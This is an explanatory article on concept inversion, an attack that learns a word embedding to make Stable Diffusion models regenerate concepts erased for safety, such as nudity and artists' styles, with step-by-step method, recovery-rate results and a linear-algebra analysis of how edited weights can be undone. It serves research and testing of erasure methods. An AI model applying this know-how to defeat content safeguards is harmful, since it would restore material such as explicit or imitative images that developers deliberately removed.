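# Recovering erased concepts from image generators with learned word embeddings

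## How text steers an image generator, and what erasure promises

Text-to-image models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Research on removing abilities from them has mostly used Stable Diffusion, a model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. Its training images came from the open web, so it can draw nudity, imitate a living painter or reproduce a celebrity's face. Concept erasure changes such a model, or the way it samples images, so that it stops producing one chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) introduced concept inversion, an attack on erased models. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged and fits one new word embedding (the vector of numbers that stands for a word inside the model) to a few example images.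 In the paper, this often brought the erased concept back. Both erasure and the attack depend on how a prompt guides image generation.

### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce the computation needed by earlier diffusion models, which worked directly on pixels and often took hundreds of GPU days to train. The first component is an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image $x$ into a smaller array of numbers $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, called the latent, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent back into an image that looks almost the same. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the latent in the first generation of the model has four channels and an eighth of the image's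 height and width, so a 512 by 512 colour image, stored as 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 16,384.

The second component does the generating, and it works only on latents. During training, the developers take the latent of a training image, add random noise to it, and have a network guess the noise. How much noise they add depends on a step number $t$. The noisy latent is a weighted sum, $z_t = a_t z + s_t \epsilon$, in which the weight $s_t$ of the noise grows with $t$ and the weight $a_t$ of the image shrinks, until at the last step $T$ almost nothing but noise remains. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is the denoising loss:

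$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon\|^2 \,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the latent, an array of the same size with entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, takes as input the noisy latent $z_t$, the step $t$, and $c$, a numerical encoding of the image's caption. The double bars with the small 2 give the squared distance between the network's prediction and the true noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ (not the encoder $\mathcal{E}$) is the average over images, captions, noise and steps.

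In this formula, the caption matters only because it helps the network estimate the noise. Given the caption "a red bus", the network can better separate the noise in a badly corrupted latent from the bus underneath. This is enough for text to control the output, even though the formula doesn't specify what a picture should show. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly runs the network to estimate the noise and removes part of it. CompVis used 50 of these steps in its own evaluations. The decoder then turns the final latent into a picture.

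### From prompt to cross-attention

To produce the encoding $c$, software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an index number in a fixed vocabulary. It adds a start marker and an end marker, pads short prompts to 77 positions and cuts off longer ones. In an example from *STEDiff* (2026), a paper on making images match their prompts more closely, "a man riding a bicycle" becomes a start marker, five word tokens and 71 end markers, because the end marker also serves as padding.

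A lookup table then replaces each index with its word embedding. In CLIP, which supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder, these vectors typically have 768 entries (*Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, 2023). At this stage, "bicycle" has the same vector in every prompt.

The text encoder is a network that converts the 77 embeddings into 77 new vectors that take context into account. Stable Diffusion's developers used CLIP's pretrained encoder and kept it fixed while they trained the denoising network. Each output vector depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it, so information about the prompt accumulates towards the end of the sequence. In the bicycle prompt, changing the last word's embedding alters 72 of the 77 output vectors, its own and those of the 71 markers after it. The markers also affect the image, because Stable Diffusion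 uses the whole sequence, whereas CLIP's own training relies mainly on the vector at the end marker. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) examines this mismatch as a source of unintended behaviour.

The 77 vectors together are $c$. They enter the denoising network, a U-Net (an image network that first shrinks its input and then enlarges it again), through its cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues define each such layer by

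$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ holds the network's current features for each location in the image, the three matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weights, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The product $QK^T$ scores every image location against every position in the prompt. The softmax function turns the scores for one location into weights that add up to one, and the location then receives the corresponding mixture of the rows of $V$. A location that will become a wheel can in this way draw heavily on the vector for "bicycle".

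*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The cross-attention layers, which take in the text, contributed to the car only when the word was present. The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed in both cases. At least some of what the network has learned about cars is therefore outside the cross-attention layers, and editing only those layers leaves it in place.

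### Points between the words

Concept inversion bypasses the lookup table, which assigns each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary a vector in a 768-dimensional space. Whatever a user types, the table can return only those $V$ vectors. The text encoder can process any vector in the space because it does arithmetic on whatever numbers it receives. For example, it accepts the vector halfway between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog", even though no token has that embedding. Nearly all vectors in the space match no token.

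An optimiser can adjust a word's vector in small steps towards a goal, which it can't do with the word itself because text is discrete. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) used this in *An Image is Worth One Word*. From three to five photographs of an object, they found a single vector that made an otherwise frozen generator draw that object, including details of a particular mug or teapot that short written descriptions missed. They attached the vector to a placeholder word and used it in ordinary sentences. They called the technique textual inversion and meant it for personalisation. Concept inversion applies it to a model that is supposed to have lost the concept.

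Some points in the embedding space may not produce a sensible picture, and finding useful ones requires a search. But the set of possible inputs is far larger than the set of possible prompts, so a test that uses only typed text examines a very small part of it.

### Classifier-free guidance

Generators rarely use the network's prediction as it stands. They exaggerate the effect of the prompt, with a method from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the developers replace the caption at random with an empty placeholder, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without text. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, CompVis dropped the text 10 percent of the time in the last stage of training. At each step of sampling the network produces both predictions, and the sampler combines them:

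$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t,t,c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, the bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. At $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $\alpha = 1$ the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and larger values move the result past that prediction in the same direction. CompVis' example code sets $\alpha$ to 7.5. Ho and Salimans write the rule as $(1+w)$ times the prediction with the prompt minus $w$ times the prediction without it, which is equivalent with $w = \alpha - 1$.

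The formula is motivated by Bayes' rule. The probability that a latent fits a caption is proportional to $p(z_t|c)/p(z_t)$, and the bracketed term approximates, up to scale, the direction in which that ratio changes fastest. Sampling with a large $\alpha$ therefore favours images that an imaginary classifier would confidently match to the prompt, but it reduces variety. Ho and Salimans caution that a real network's predictions need not correspond to any actual classifier, so this reasoning explains the formula's origin but doesn't prove that it works.

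If erasure made the model's prediction for "Van Gogh" identical to its prediction for no text, the difference that the guidance scale multiplies would be zero, and the name could not bring the style back at any scale. Another vector might still produce a difference that points towards Van Gogh.

### Why developers erase after training

An alternative to erasure is to keep unwanted images out of the training data. According to CompVis' model card, the data behind Stable Diffusion contain adult material, and the model is not fit for products without further safety measures. But filters miss some images. Pham and colleagues cite studies of LAION-400M, a common training set of images and captions, in which many offensive images survived the standard filters. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained it on data from which they had tried to remove explicit images. Gandikota and colleagues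 tested it on the 4,703 prompts of the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark (I2P), many of which never mention nudity, and counted the images in which an automatic detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 such images and version 2.0 produced 417, a reduction of slightly less than half. Users also complained that image quality had suffered, but retraining is so expensive that it is hard to establish which change in the data caused which effect.

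That expense is the second reason. CompVis puts the training of the first generation at 150,000 GPU hours, and Gandikota and colleagues use the same figure for the retraining that produced version 2.0. Few developers can afford to retrain each time someone finds a new problem, and many problems are discovered only after release, as when an artist finds that a public model imitates her work. Removing known images from the training data would not help much either, since nobody can list all the pictures from which a model learned what nudity looks like.

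Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the target concept and 1,000 training updates, each on a single example. The last training stage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 225,000 updates on batches of 2,048. On the same benchmark, ESD reduced the count from 796 to 134, a larger reduction than filtering achieved.

The first release of Stable Diffusion already had a simpler safeguard, a filter that blocked images it classified as explicit. Because the code was public, anyone who ran the model on their own computer could turn the filter off.

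### What erasure methods change, and what their authors claim

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide the methods into three families:

- **Fine-tuned weights:** methods such as ESD, Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts continue training the model for a short time, with an objective that changes its response to the target concept.
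- **Weights edited by a formula:** methods such as Unified Concept Editing calculate new cross-attention matrices in one step, as the solution to a least-squares problem, so that the words for the target concept yield the output of some other concept.
- **Steered sampling:** methods such as Safe Latent Diffusion and Negative Prompt leave all weights unchanged and modify the guidance formula, pushing each denoising step away from the target concept.

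In their conference slides, Pham and colleagues use a coarser division and group Unified Concept Editing with the fine-tuning methods. This makes sense for an attacker, who mainly needs to know whether the weights have changed. That distinction also matters to people who run a model on their own computers, because they can remove steering as easily as a filter but can't simply turn off an edit to the weights.

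Gandikota and colleagues argue for ESD on the basis of this difference. They claim on their project page that "it is not easy to circumvent because it modifies weights". In their paper's abstract they go further, claiming that even a user with access to the weights cannot circumvent it. If so, an erased model would be safe to publish.

In a study of ESD, 13 participants rated on a five-point scale whether an image came from a given artist. Images from the original model averaged 3.21, images from ESD 1.12, and the artists' real works 3.85. Across ten object classes, the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent. Recognition of the other nine classes also dropped, from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Erasure was less effective for churches, which the classifier still recognised in 54.2 percent of images, down from 73.8 percent.

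All these experiments, however, used typed prompts. They support the claim that a user who asks for the concept in words will usually fail to get it. They do not test a user who has the weights and gives the text encoder their own vector instead of one from the lookup table, although the abstract's claim covers that user too. Kim and Qi's survey has the same gap in its definition of the goal. It describes erasure as preventing the target concept "across all inputs", but its formal objective requires only that a prompt which includes the concept should not produce an image of it. A learned embedding is not a prompt in that sense.

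## How the attack learns an embedding for an erased concept

Concept inversion applies textual inversion, the personalisation technique of Gal and colleagues, to a generator from which a concept has been erased. For most erasure methods, Pham and colleagues didn't alter the technique.

### Textual inversion

Gal and colleagues wanted to add a user's own objects to a generator without retraining it. Fine-tuning, which means training the model's weights further on a few new images, typically damages what the model could do before. They therefore left the generator alone and searched for a vector that would make it reproduce a handful of example images:

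$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v)) - \epsilon\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the placeholder word, and $c(v)$ is the text encoder's output for a caption that contains the placeholder. The notation $\arg\min_v$ means the value of $v$ that minimises the denoising loss from the generator's training, averaged over the example images. Whereas the original training adjusted the weights $\theta$, textual inversion adjusts only $v$ and keeps the weights of the denoising network and the text encoder fixed, along with the embeddings of all real words.

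For each example image, the program makes a caption from a random phrase like "a photo of", followed by the placeholder. For a style, the phrase describes a painting in the style of the placeholder. The rest of the caption deliberately contains almost no information about the image, so the loss can fall only if $v$ comes to represent what the examples have in common. The search starts from the embedding of a rough one-word description, such as "sculpture" or "cat".

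Gal and colleagues used a latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion weights and a BERT text encoder rather than CLIP. Learning each concept took 5,000 steps, or roughly two hours on two V100 GPUs. They also tried two and three vectors per concept, but a single vector reproduced the examples about as well, and its images followed the rest of the prompt better. Vectors that moved far from the embeddings of real words captured more detail but were harder to combine with other words.

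These comparisons used a CLIP-based similarity score, which is more sensitive to a picture's subject than to exact shapes. The method's developers acknowledge that it may struggle with precise shapes and capture only an object's general character. That is enough for an attacker who wants to recover an erased style or class of object. Faces are harder to recover, and Gal and colleagues judged in 2022 that their embeddings did not preserve a person's identity well enough to make forgery a concern.

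### One learning step on an erased model

Pham and colleagues call their attack Concept Inversion (CI). Some later papers abbreviate it as CCE, from the title of the paper that introduced it. For example, *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) lists it as "Circumventing-Concept-Erasure". CI and CCE results are for the same attack, although the settings can differ.

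Pham and colleagues used standard textual inversion against the five methods that change weights: ESD, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts. It failed against Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steer sampling, so they rewrote the objective for those two. With a weight-editing method, one step of the attack runs as follows:

1. The program picks an example image of the target concept, and the encoder compresses it into a latent $z$.
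2. It draws a random step number $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the noise into the latent to get $z_t$.
3. It takes a neutral caption and inserts the current vector $v$ at the placeholder's position. The text encoder turns the whole caption into $c(v)$.
4. The erased model receives $z_t$, $t$ and $c(v)$ and predicts the noise. The program compares this prediction with the noise it added.
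5. Working backwards through the denoising network and then the text encoder, the program calculates how the error would change if each entry of $v$ changed slightly. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient.
6. It moves $v$ a small distance in the direction that reduces the error, and changes nothing else.

In mathematical terms, steps 5 and 6 apply the chain rule:

$$\nabla_v L = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial c}{\partial v}\right)^{T}\left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial c}\right)^{T}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v)) - \epsilon\big)\right], \qquad v \leftarrow v - \lambda\,\nabla_v L$$

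The last factor in the brackets is the prediction error. The factor $\partial \epsilon_\theta/\partial c$ is how the network's prediction changes with the encoded text, and $\partial c/\partial v$ is how the encoded text changes with the placeholder's vector. $\lambda$ sets the size of the move. Practical optimisers refine this rule. Both derivatives depend on the weights, so an attacker who can only send prompts to a service and look at the images can't compute them.

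The attacker learns only one vector, $v$, but changing it alters the text encoder's output at its own position and every later one, as with any word's embedding. The erased model's cross-attention layers use the outputs at all of these positions.

Concept inversion gets its information about the target concept from example images and the rest from the erased model. Its objective doesn't contain the concept's name, a classifier that recognises it, or any output of the original model. For weight-editing methods, the published objective compares the erased model's noise prediction with the noise that the program added. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes an erasure method, inaccurately describes the attack on such methods as minimising the distance between the noise predictions for the erased concept and for the new token. The difference affects what an attacker needs. Concept inversion doesn't need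 the original model, but Prompting4Debugging (P4D), an attack that produces typed prompts, needs a copy of it because it tries to match that model's predictions. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses the original model, recovering concepts by adding signals recorded inside it to the erased one.

After the search, $v$ can be used in a prompt like any other word's embedding. For styles, objects and people, Pham and colleagues replaced the concept's name in the prompt with the placeholder. For nudity, they added the placeholder to the front of the prompts in the I2P benchmark. The learning step uses the prediction with the caption, without guidance, but the sampler applies classifier-free guidance as usual, which amplifies the effect of $v$.

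### What the attacker has, and may not change

Pham and colleagues assume that the attacker has the weights and components of the erased model, knows which erasure method the developers used, can find example images of the target concept (for instance, with an image search engine), and has a moderately large amount of computing power. They also assume that the attacker cannot modify the erased model's weights.

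The attacker needs to know the erasure method mainly when it steers sampling, because the attack's objective must then include the steering formula. The procedure is the same for all methods that edit the model's weights. The attack always requires access to the weights, so it is a white-box attack, meaning one that relies on full access to the model's internals.

The attack keeps the erased model's weights fixed so that it can test whether erasure removed the concept. Pham and colleagues point out that anyone could trivially restore a concept by fine-tuning the erased model on enough images of it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that efficiently restores the concept by reversing ESD's objective, training the model's predictions towards the target concept instead of away from it. But fine-tuning can alter hundreds of millions of weights, enough to teach a model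 something it never knew, so restoring a concept this way would be little evidence of whether the erasure had removed anything. If the weights stay fixed, a recovered image has to come from the erased model itself, with only one new input vector to guide it. Control experiments are still needed to determine whether even this proves that the model retained the concept.

The restriction doesn't describe real attackers well, because people who have a copy of the weights can normally change them. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their setting has limited practicality, but defend it for what it reveals about erasure methods. Their results are therefore better evidence about those methods than about what a determined attacker would do.

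### The scale of the attack

Pham and colleagues used 6 images to learn a style, 25 for a person, 30 for an object and 382 for nudity. They trained each embedding on one A100 GPU with four examples per step, for 1,000 steps, or 5,000 for a person. Training therefore used 4,000 noisy examples for a style and 20,000 for a person. Each of the six style images appeared almost 670 times on average, each time with fresh noise at a random level.

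Later papers use the same idea with different settings. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* used 30 images from a generator as the examples for an object, whereas Pham and colleagues assume the attacker finds images on the web. Recovery rates (the share of generated images in which a classifier or detector finds the target concept) are therefore not directly comparable between papers, even when they name the same attack and the same erased concept.

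The attack learns an embedding of 768 numbers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the denoising network has about 860 million weights and the text encoder another 123 million. The latent of a single image contains 16,384 numbers, so the embedding is too small to store the example images in any detail. Most of what appears in a recovered picture must therefore come from the erased model's weights.

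But this doesn't settle what the weights contained. Gal and colleagues also used single vectors to draw one-off mugs and teapots that were probably missing from the training data. The generator could assemble these from shapes, materials and patterns it had learned elsewhere, and an erased model might build a picture of the target concept in the same way.

Erasure is also fast. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, list one hour for removing Van Gogh's style with the version of ESD that edits cross-attention, and ten minutes with UCE. Their own method takes seven to eight seconds. It uses a loss very similar to that of textual inversion, but in reverse, using four images of the target concept to adjust parts of the text encoder so that the denoising error grows. These timings come from different hardware and settings,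 so they show only the order of magnitude. An attacker who needed two hours per concept, as Gal and colleagues did, would spend somewhat longer than a developer who runs ESD, and far longer than one who runs the fastest methods.

### Learned embeddings and typed adversarial prompts

Other attacks look for adversarial prompts, strings of real tokens that make an erased model draw the target concept even if they make no sense to a reader. *AEGIS* describes how two of them work:

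- P4D first optimises vectors in the embedding space, as concept inversion does, and then replaces them with real tokens.
- Ring-A-Bell collects pairs of prompts with and without the target concept and averages the differences between their encodings. It then uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find tokens whose encoding contains this average difference.

Let $E$ be the set of the $V$ vectors in the lookup table, the only ones available to a typed prompt. Since $E$ lies inside the space of all 768-entry vectors, the best vector overall can do no worse on the denoising loss than the best single token:

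$$\min_{v \in \mathbb{R}^{768}} L(v) \;\le\; \min_{v \in E} L(v)$$

The inequality compares one vector with one token. A five-token prompt has $V^5$ possible combinations, and a single learned vector can't match all of them. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* tests UnlearnDiffAtk, another prompt attack, with five tokens. The inequality also describes only the best possible vector, and a step-by-step search may stop at a worse one. In practice, the continuous space helps because the optimiser can follow the gradient directly, without rounding its result to the nearest word.

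Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, ran both kinds of attack on the same erased models. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, a method whose training includes adversarial prompts. For the typed attack they used Ring-A-Bell. They also learned embeddings in two ways, on the erased model and on the original model, and used both sets on the erased model. An automatic detector counted the images that contained the erased object, with these recovery rates in percent:

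| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Ring-A-Bell prompt | Embedding learned on erased model | Embedding learned on original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5 | 66.7 | 91.1 | 41.2 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 36.9 | 90.4 | 35.7 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 14.8 | 56.0 | 12.4 |

Before erasure, the model produced the object in 96.1 percent of images with ordinary prompts. Embeddings learned on the erased models came close to that rate for ESD and UCE, and far exceeded the typed prompts for all three methods. Concept inversion both searches a continuous space and uses the erased model's gradients, which Ring-A-Bell does not use to find its prompts, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

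Embeddings learned on the original model are also free vectors that match no real token, yet they did worse than Ring-A-Bell against ESD and no better against UCE and Receler. Much of the attack's strength therefore seems to come from fitting the vector to the particular erased model. Adding slight random noise to the example images before learning on the original model raised the rates to 74.0 percent for ESD and 54.2 percent for UCE, above those for the typed prompts, but barely changed Receler's. Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to a shift in the embedding's meaning that makes the concept harder to suppress.

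They learned a separate embedding from each example image, with 1,500 steps, instead of one embedding from a varied set. An embedding fitted to a single image can specialise in that image, so their rates don't show how well concept inversion works when one embedding has to cover a whole concept.

### Who could use a learned embedding

No one can type a learned embedding into a text box, because the lookup table doesn't contain it. A company that runs an erased model on its own servers and accepts only text is therefore safe from concept inversion, but not from adversarial prompts. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) similarly lists concept inversion among the white-box attacks and Ring-A-Bell among those that need only the ability to send the model prompts.

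Some services and programs accept learned embeddings so that customers can personalise their images. A customer without the erased weights could learn an embedding on a public model with the same architecture and upload it. The test with embeddings from the original model covers this case. Recovery rates for UCE and ESD were 35.7 to 41.2 percent, well below those of the full attack but above those for ordinary prompts.

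People who run an erased model on their own computers have everything the attack requires. White-box access is normal for Stable Diffusion because anyone can download its weights. Weng and colleagues consider such access rarely realistic, which may be true for commercial services. The learned embedding is 768 numbers and fits in a file of about three kilobytes, so one person with a GPU could learn it and share it with others who run the same erased model.

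Such users could more easily fine-tune the model, or use the original if its developers have published it. Concept inversion would help them mainly when only the erased version is available and they lack the means to fine-tune it. It is more useful to developers, who can use it to test an erased model before releasing it. Pham and colleagues recommend this kind of testing instead of evaluations that only try mild variations of the original prompt.

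## Why an edited model can still be reached

Concept inversion often recovers an erased concept, but the recovered images don't show why the edited weights can still produce it. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is the easiest method to analyse. It calculates the new weights with a formula instead of training them, so linear algebra is enough to find which inputs still produce the old response.

### An edit with an exact solution

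The method in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the cross-attention matrices that turn the encoded prompt into keys and values. It leaves the text encoder and the rest of the denoising network unchanged. Below, $c$ is one of the 77 vectors that the text encoder outputs for a prompt, and $W$ is either $W_K$ or $W_V$ in any one layer.

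The developer makes two lists of texts. List $E$ contains the texts to erase, each with an encoded vector $c_i$ and an anchor $c_i^*$, the harmless concept that takes its place. For an artist's name the anchor might be "art", and for nudity it is the empty prompt. List $P$ contains texts to preserve, with encoded vectors $c_j$. UCE then chooses the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E}\|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

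The first sum is small when the new matrix responds to each erased text as the old matrix responded to its anchor. The second is small when the responses to the preserved texts hardly change. The minimum lies where the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{i \in E}(W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*)\,c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P}(W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j)\,c_j^T = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

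$$W^{\text{new}} = W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span all 768 dimensions of the encoded space, and a short list of vectors does not span them. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add 768 artificial preservation terms, one along each axis. These terms also pull the response to every input, including the erased text, slightly back towards what it was before the edit.

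Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the calculation takes about a second on one graphics card and changes 2.23 percent of the denoising network's weights. Methods from 2026 still start from the same least-squares problem. One of them, described in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, applies it only to the value matrices.

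The objective specifies the matrix's output only for the listed vectors. Because the matrix is linear, its output for any other input follows from those, whether or not the developer wants that result.

### Solving for the input that undoes the edit

Gong and colleagues looked for inputs that undo such an edit. Their erasure method, RECE, first applies UCE. If a user then types "nudity", the model draws landscapes or unrelated pictures. Next, RECE looks for a vector $c'$ to which the edited matrices respond as the old matrices responded to $c$, the encoded vector of "nudity":

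$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \|W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c\|^2$$

The index $i$ runs over the key and value matrices of all layers. Setting the derivative with respect to $c'$ to zero again gives a closed-form solution:

$$c' = \Big(\sum_i (W_i^{\text{new}})^T W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i (W_i^{\text{new}})^T W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)\,c$$

When Gong and colleagues gave this vector to the network as its text conditioning, the edited model generated nude images again. They support this step with sample images rather than a recovery rate.

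RECE then erases $c'$ as well and repeats the cycle. Directly erasing the derived vectors damaged the model's images of unrelated things, so Gong and colleagues added a penalty $\lambda\|c'\|^2$ to the search to favour short vectors. In a trial of five rounds, only the vectors from the first three still produced nudity.

RECE's search is a linear counterpart of concept inversion. Both keep the erased model's weights fixed and solve for an input. RECE compares keys and values, which requires the original model's matrices, while concept inversion compares noise predictions on example images. RECE also solves directly for an encoded vector, bypassing the text encoder. These simplifications allow an exact solution.

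### A worked example

Suppose that a single matrix has three inputs and two outputs:

$$W^{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The concept is the input $(1,0,0)$, which the old matrix maps to $(1,0)$. The edit must map it to $(0,1)$ instead and keep the outputs for the other two axes unchanged. Without the artificial preservation terms, UCE can meet all three requirements exactly by replacing only the first column of the matrix.

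| Input | Old matrix | Edited matrix |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$, the concept | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $(0,1,0)$, preserved | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $(0,0,1)$, preserved | $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| $(0,-1,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| $(-0.5,-0.5,1)$ | $(0.5,0.5)$ | $(1,0)$ |

The edited matrix outputs $(1,0)$, the concept's old output, for every input of the form $(s,-1-s,1)$, where $s$ is any number. The old matrix turns such an input into $(s+1,-s)$, which equals $(1,0)$ only when $s=0$.

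The input $(0,-1,1)$ was already a second way to get the concept's output before the edit. It is the third axis minus the second, and the edit preserves the responses to both, so it also preserves the response to their difference. To block this input, the developer would have to change one of the responses the edit was supposed to keep. Pham and colleagues found that embeddings learned on an erased model also produce the concept in the original model, which is consistent with this kind of route.

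The input $(-0.5,-0.5,1)$ restores the concept only because of the edit, since the old matrix mapped it to something else. It is the shortest input that restores the concept, and the result of RECE's formula with the penalty approaches it as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives roughly $(-0.41,-0.41,0.87)$, which the edited matrix maps to $(0.87,0.04)$, close to the target. Without the penalty, the formula gives no answer here, because infinitely many inputs fit equally well and the matrix in the formula has no inverse.

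The outcome changes if the old matrix is the two-by-two identity, which returns its input unchanged. Sending $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and preserving $(0,1)$ gives

$$W^{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first output is now zero for every input, so no input can produce $(1,0)$. RECE's formula returns the zero vector, which is useless to an attacker. In the three-input matrix, the remaining inputs could still combine to produce the lost output, but here only one independent input is left after the edit, and it can't produce two independent outputs.

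### All the layers at once

Every key and value matrix in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers takes 768 inputs (*Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation*, 2026), but the number of outputs depends on the layer. Version 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers (*P+*, 2023). Based on the widths given in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), five of them have 320 outputs per matrix, five have 640 and six have 1,280.

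On its own, a matrix with 320 or 640 outputs resembles the three-input example. A matrix with 320 outputs ignores at least 448 of the 768 input dimensions, which gives an attacker a lot of freedom to find a substitute. The matrices with 1,280 outputs have more outputs than inputs, so they don't leave this freedom. The attacker also needs a single vector that works for both keys and values in all 16 layers. Together, the 32 matrices have 24,960 rows, which gives 24,960 equations with 768 unknowns. If the 32 edits were unrelated, an exact solution would almost never exist.

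UCE's edits are closely related, however. In its formula, the old matrix is multiplied by a factor $M$ that depends only on the two lists of texts:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W^{\text{old}} M$$

$M$ is the same for the keys and values in every layer. If a vector satisfies $Mc' = c$, then $W^{\text{new}}c' = W^{\text{old}}c$ in every layer. The 24,960 equations therefore reduce to 768, which have an exact solution whenever $M$ is invertible.

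For a single erased concept, the solution is short enough to write down. Let $S = \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T$, including the artificial preservation terms, which ensure that $S$ has an inverse. Then

$$c' = c + \kappa\,(c - c^*), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c^T S^{-1} c}{1 + c^T S^{-1} c^*}$$

The edit pulls the concept towards the anchor, so the restoring vector starts at the concept and moves directly away from the anchor, far enough to cancel the pull. This vector exists unless the denominator is zero. $\kappa$ is usually larger when the edit pulls harder relative to the preservation terms.

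The two-by-two example was unreachable only because it had no term that pulled the erased input back towards its old response. Gong and colleagues' version of UCE has such a term, with a weight of 0.1, and gives the preserved texts a weight of 0.1 too. With these weights, the example becomes

$$W^{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix}1/11&0\\10/11&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \kappa = 10, \qquad c' = (11,-10)$$

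The edited matrix maps $(11,-10)$ to exactly $(1,0)$. The edit left an eleventh of the old response in place, and a large enough input restores it to full strength.

The same reasoning applies to whole prompts. An attacker who could set all 77 encoded vectors could multiply each by the inverse of $M$, do the same for the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, and get the original model's images back, apart from rounding errors. This also holds for RECE, because each of its rounds multiplies the matrices by another factor that all layers share, so an exact restoring vector normally still exists after the last round. The length penalty steers RECE's search away from that vector if it is long. The clean images from the later rounds are therefore evidence only that the vectors favoured by the penalised search had stopped working. In Gong and colleagues' tests, two typed attacks still recovered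 nudity with about 65 percent of the prompts.

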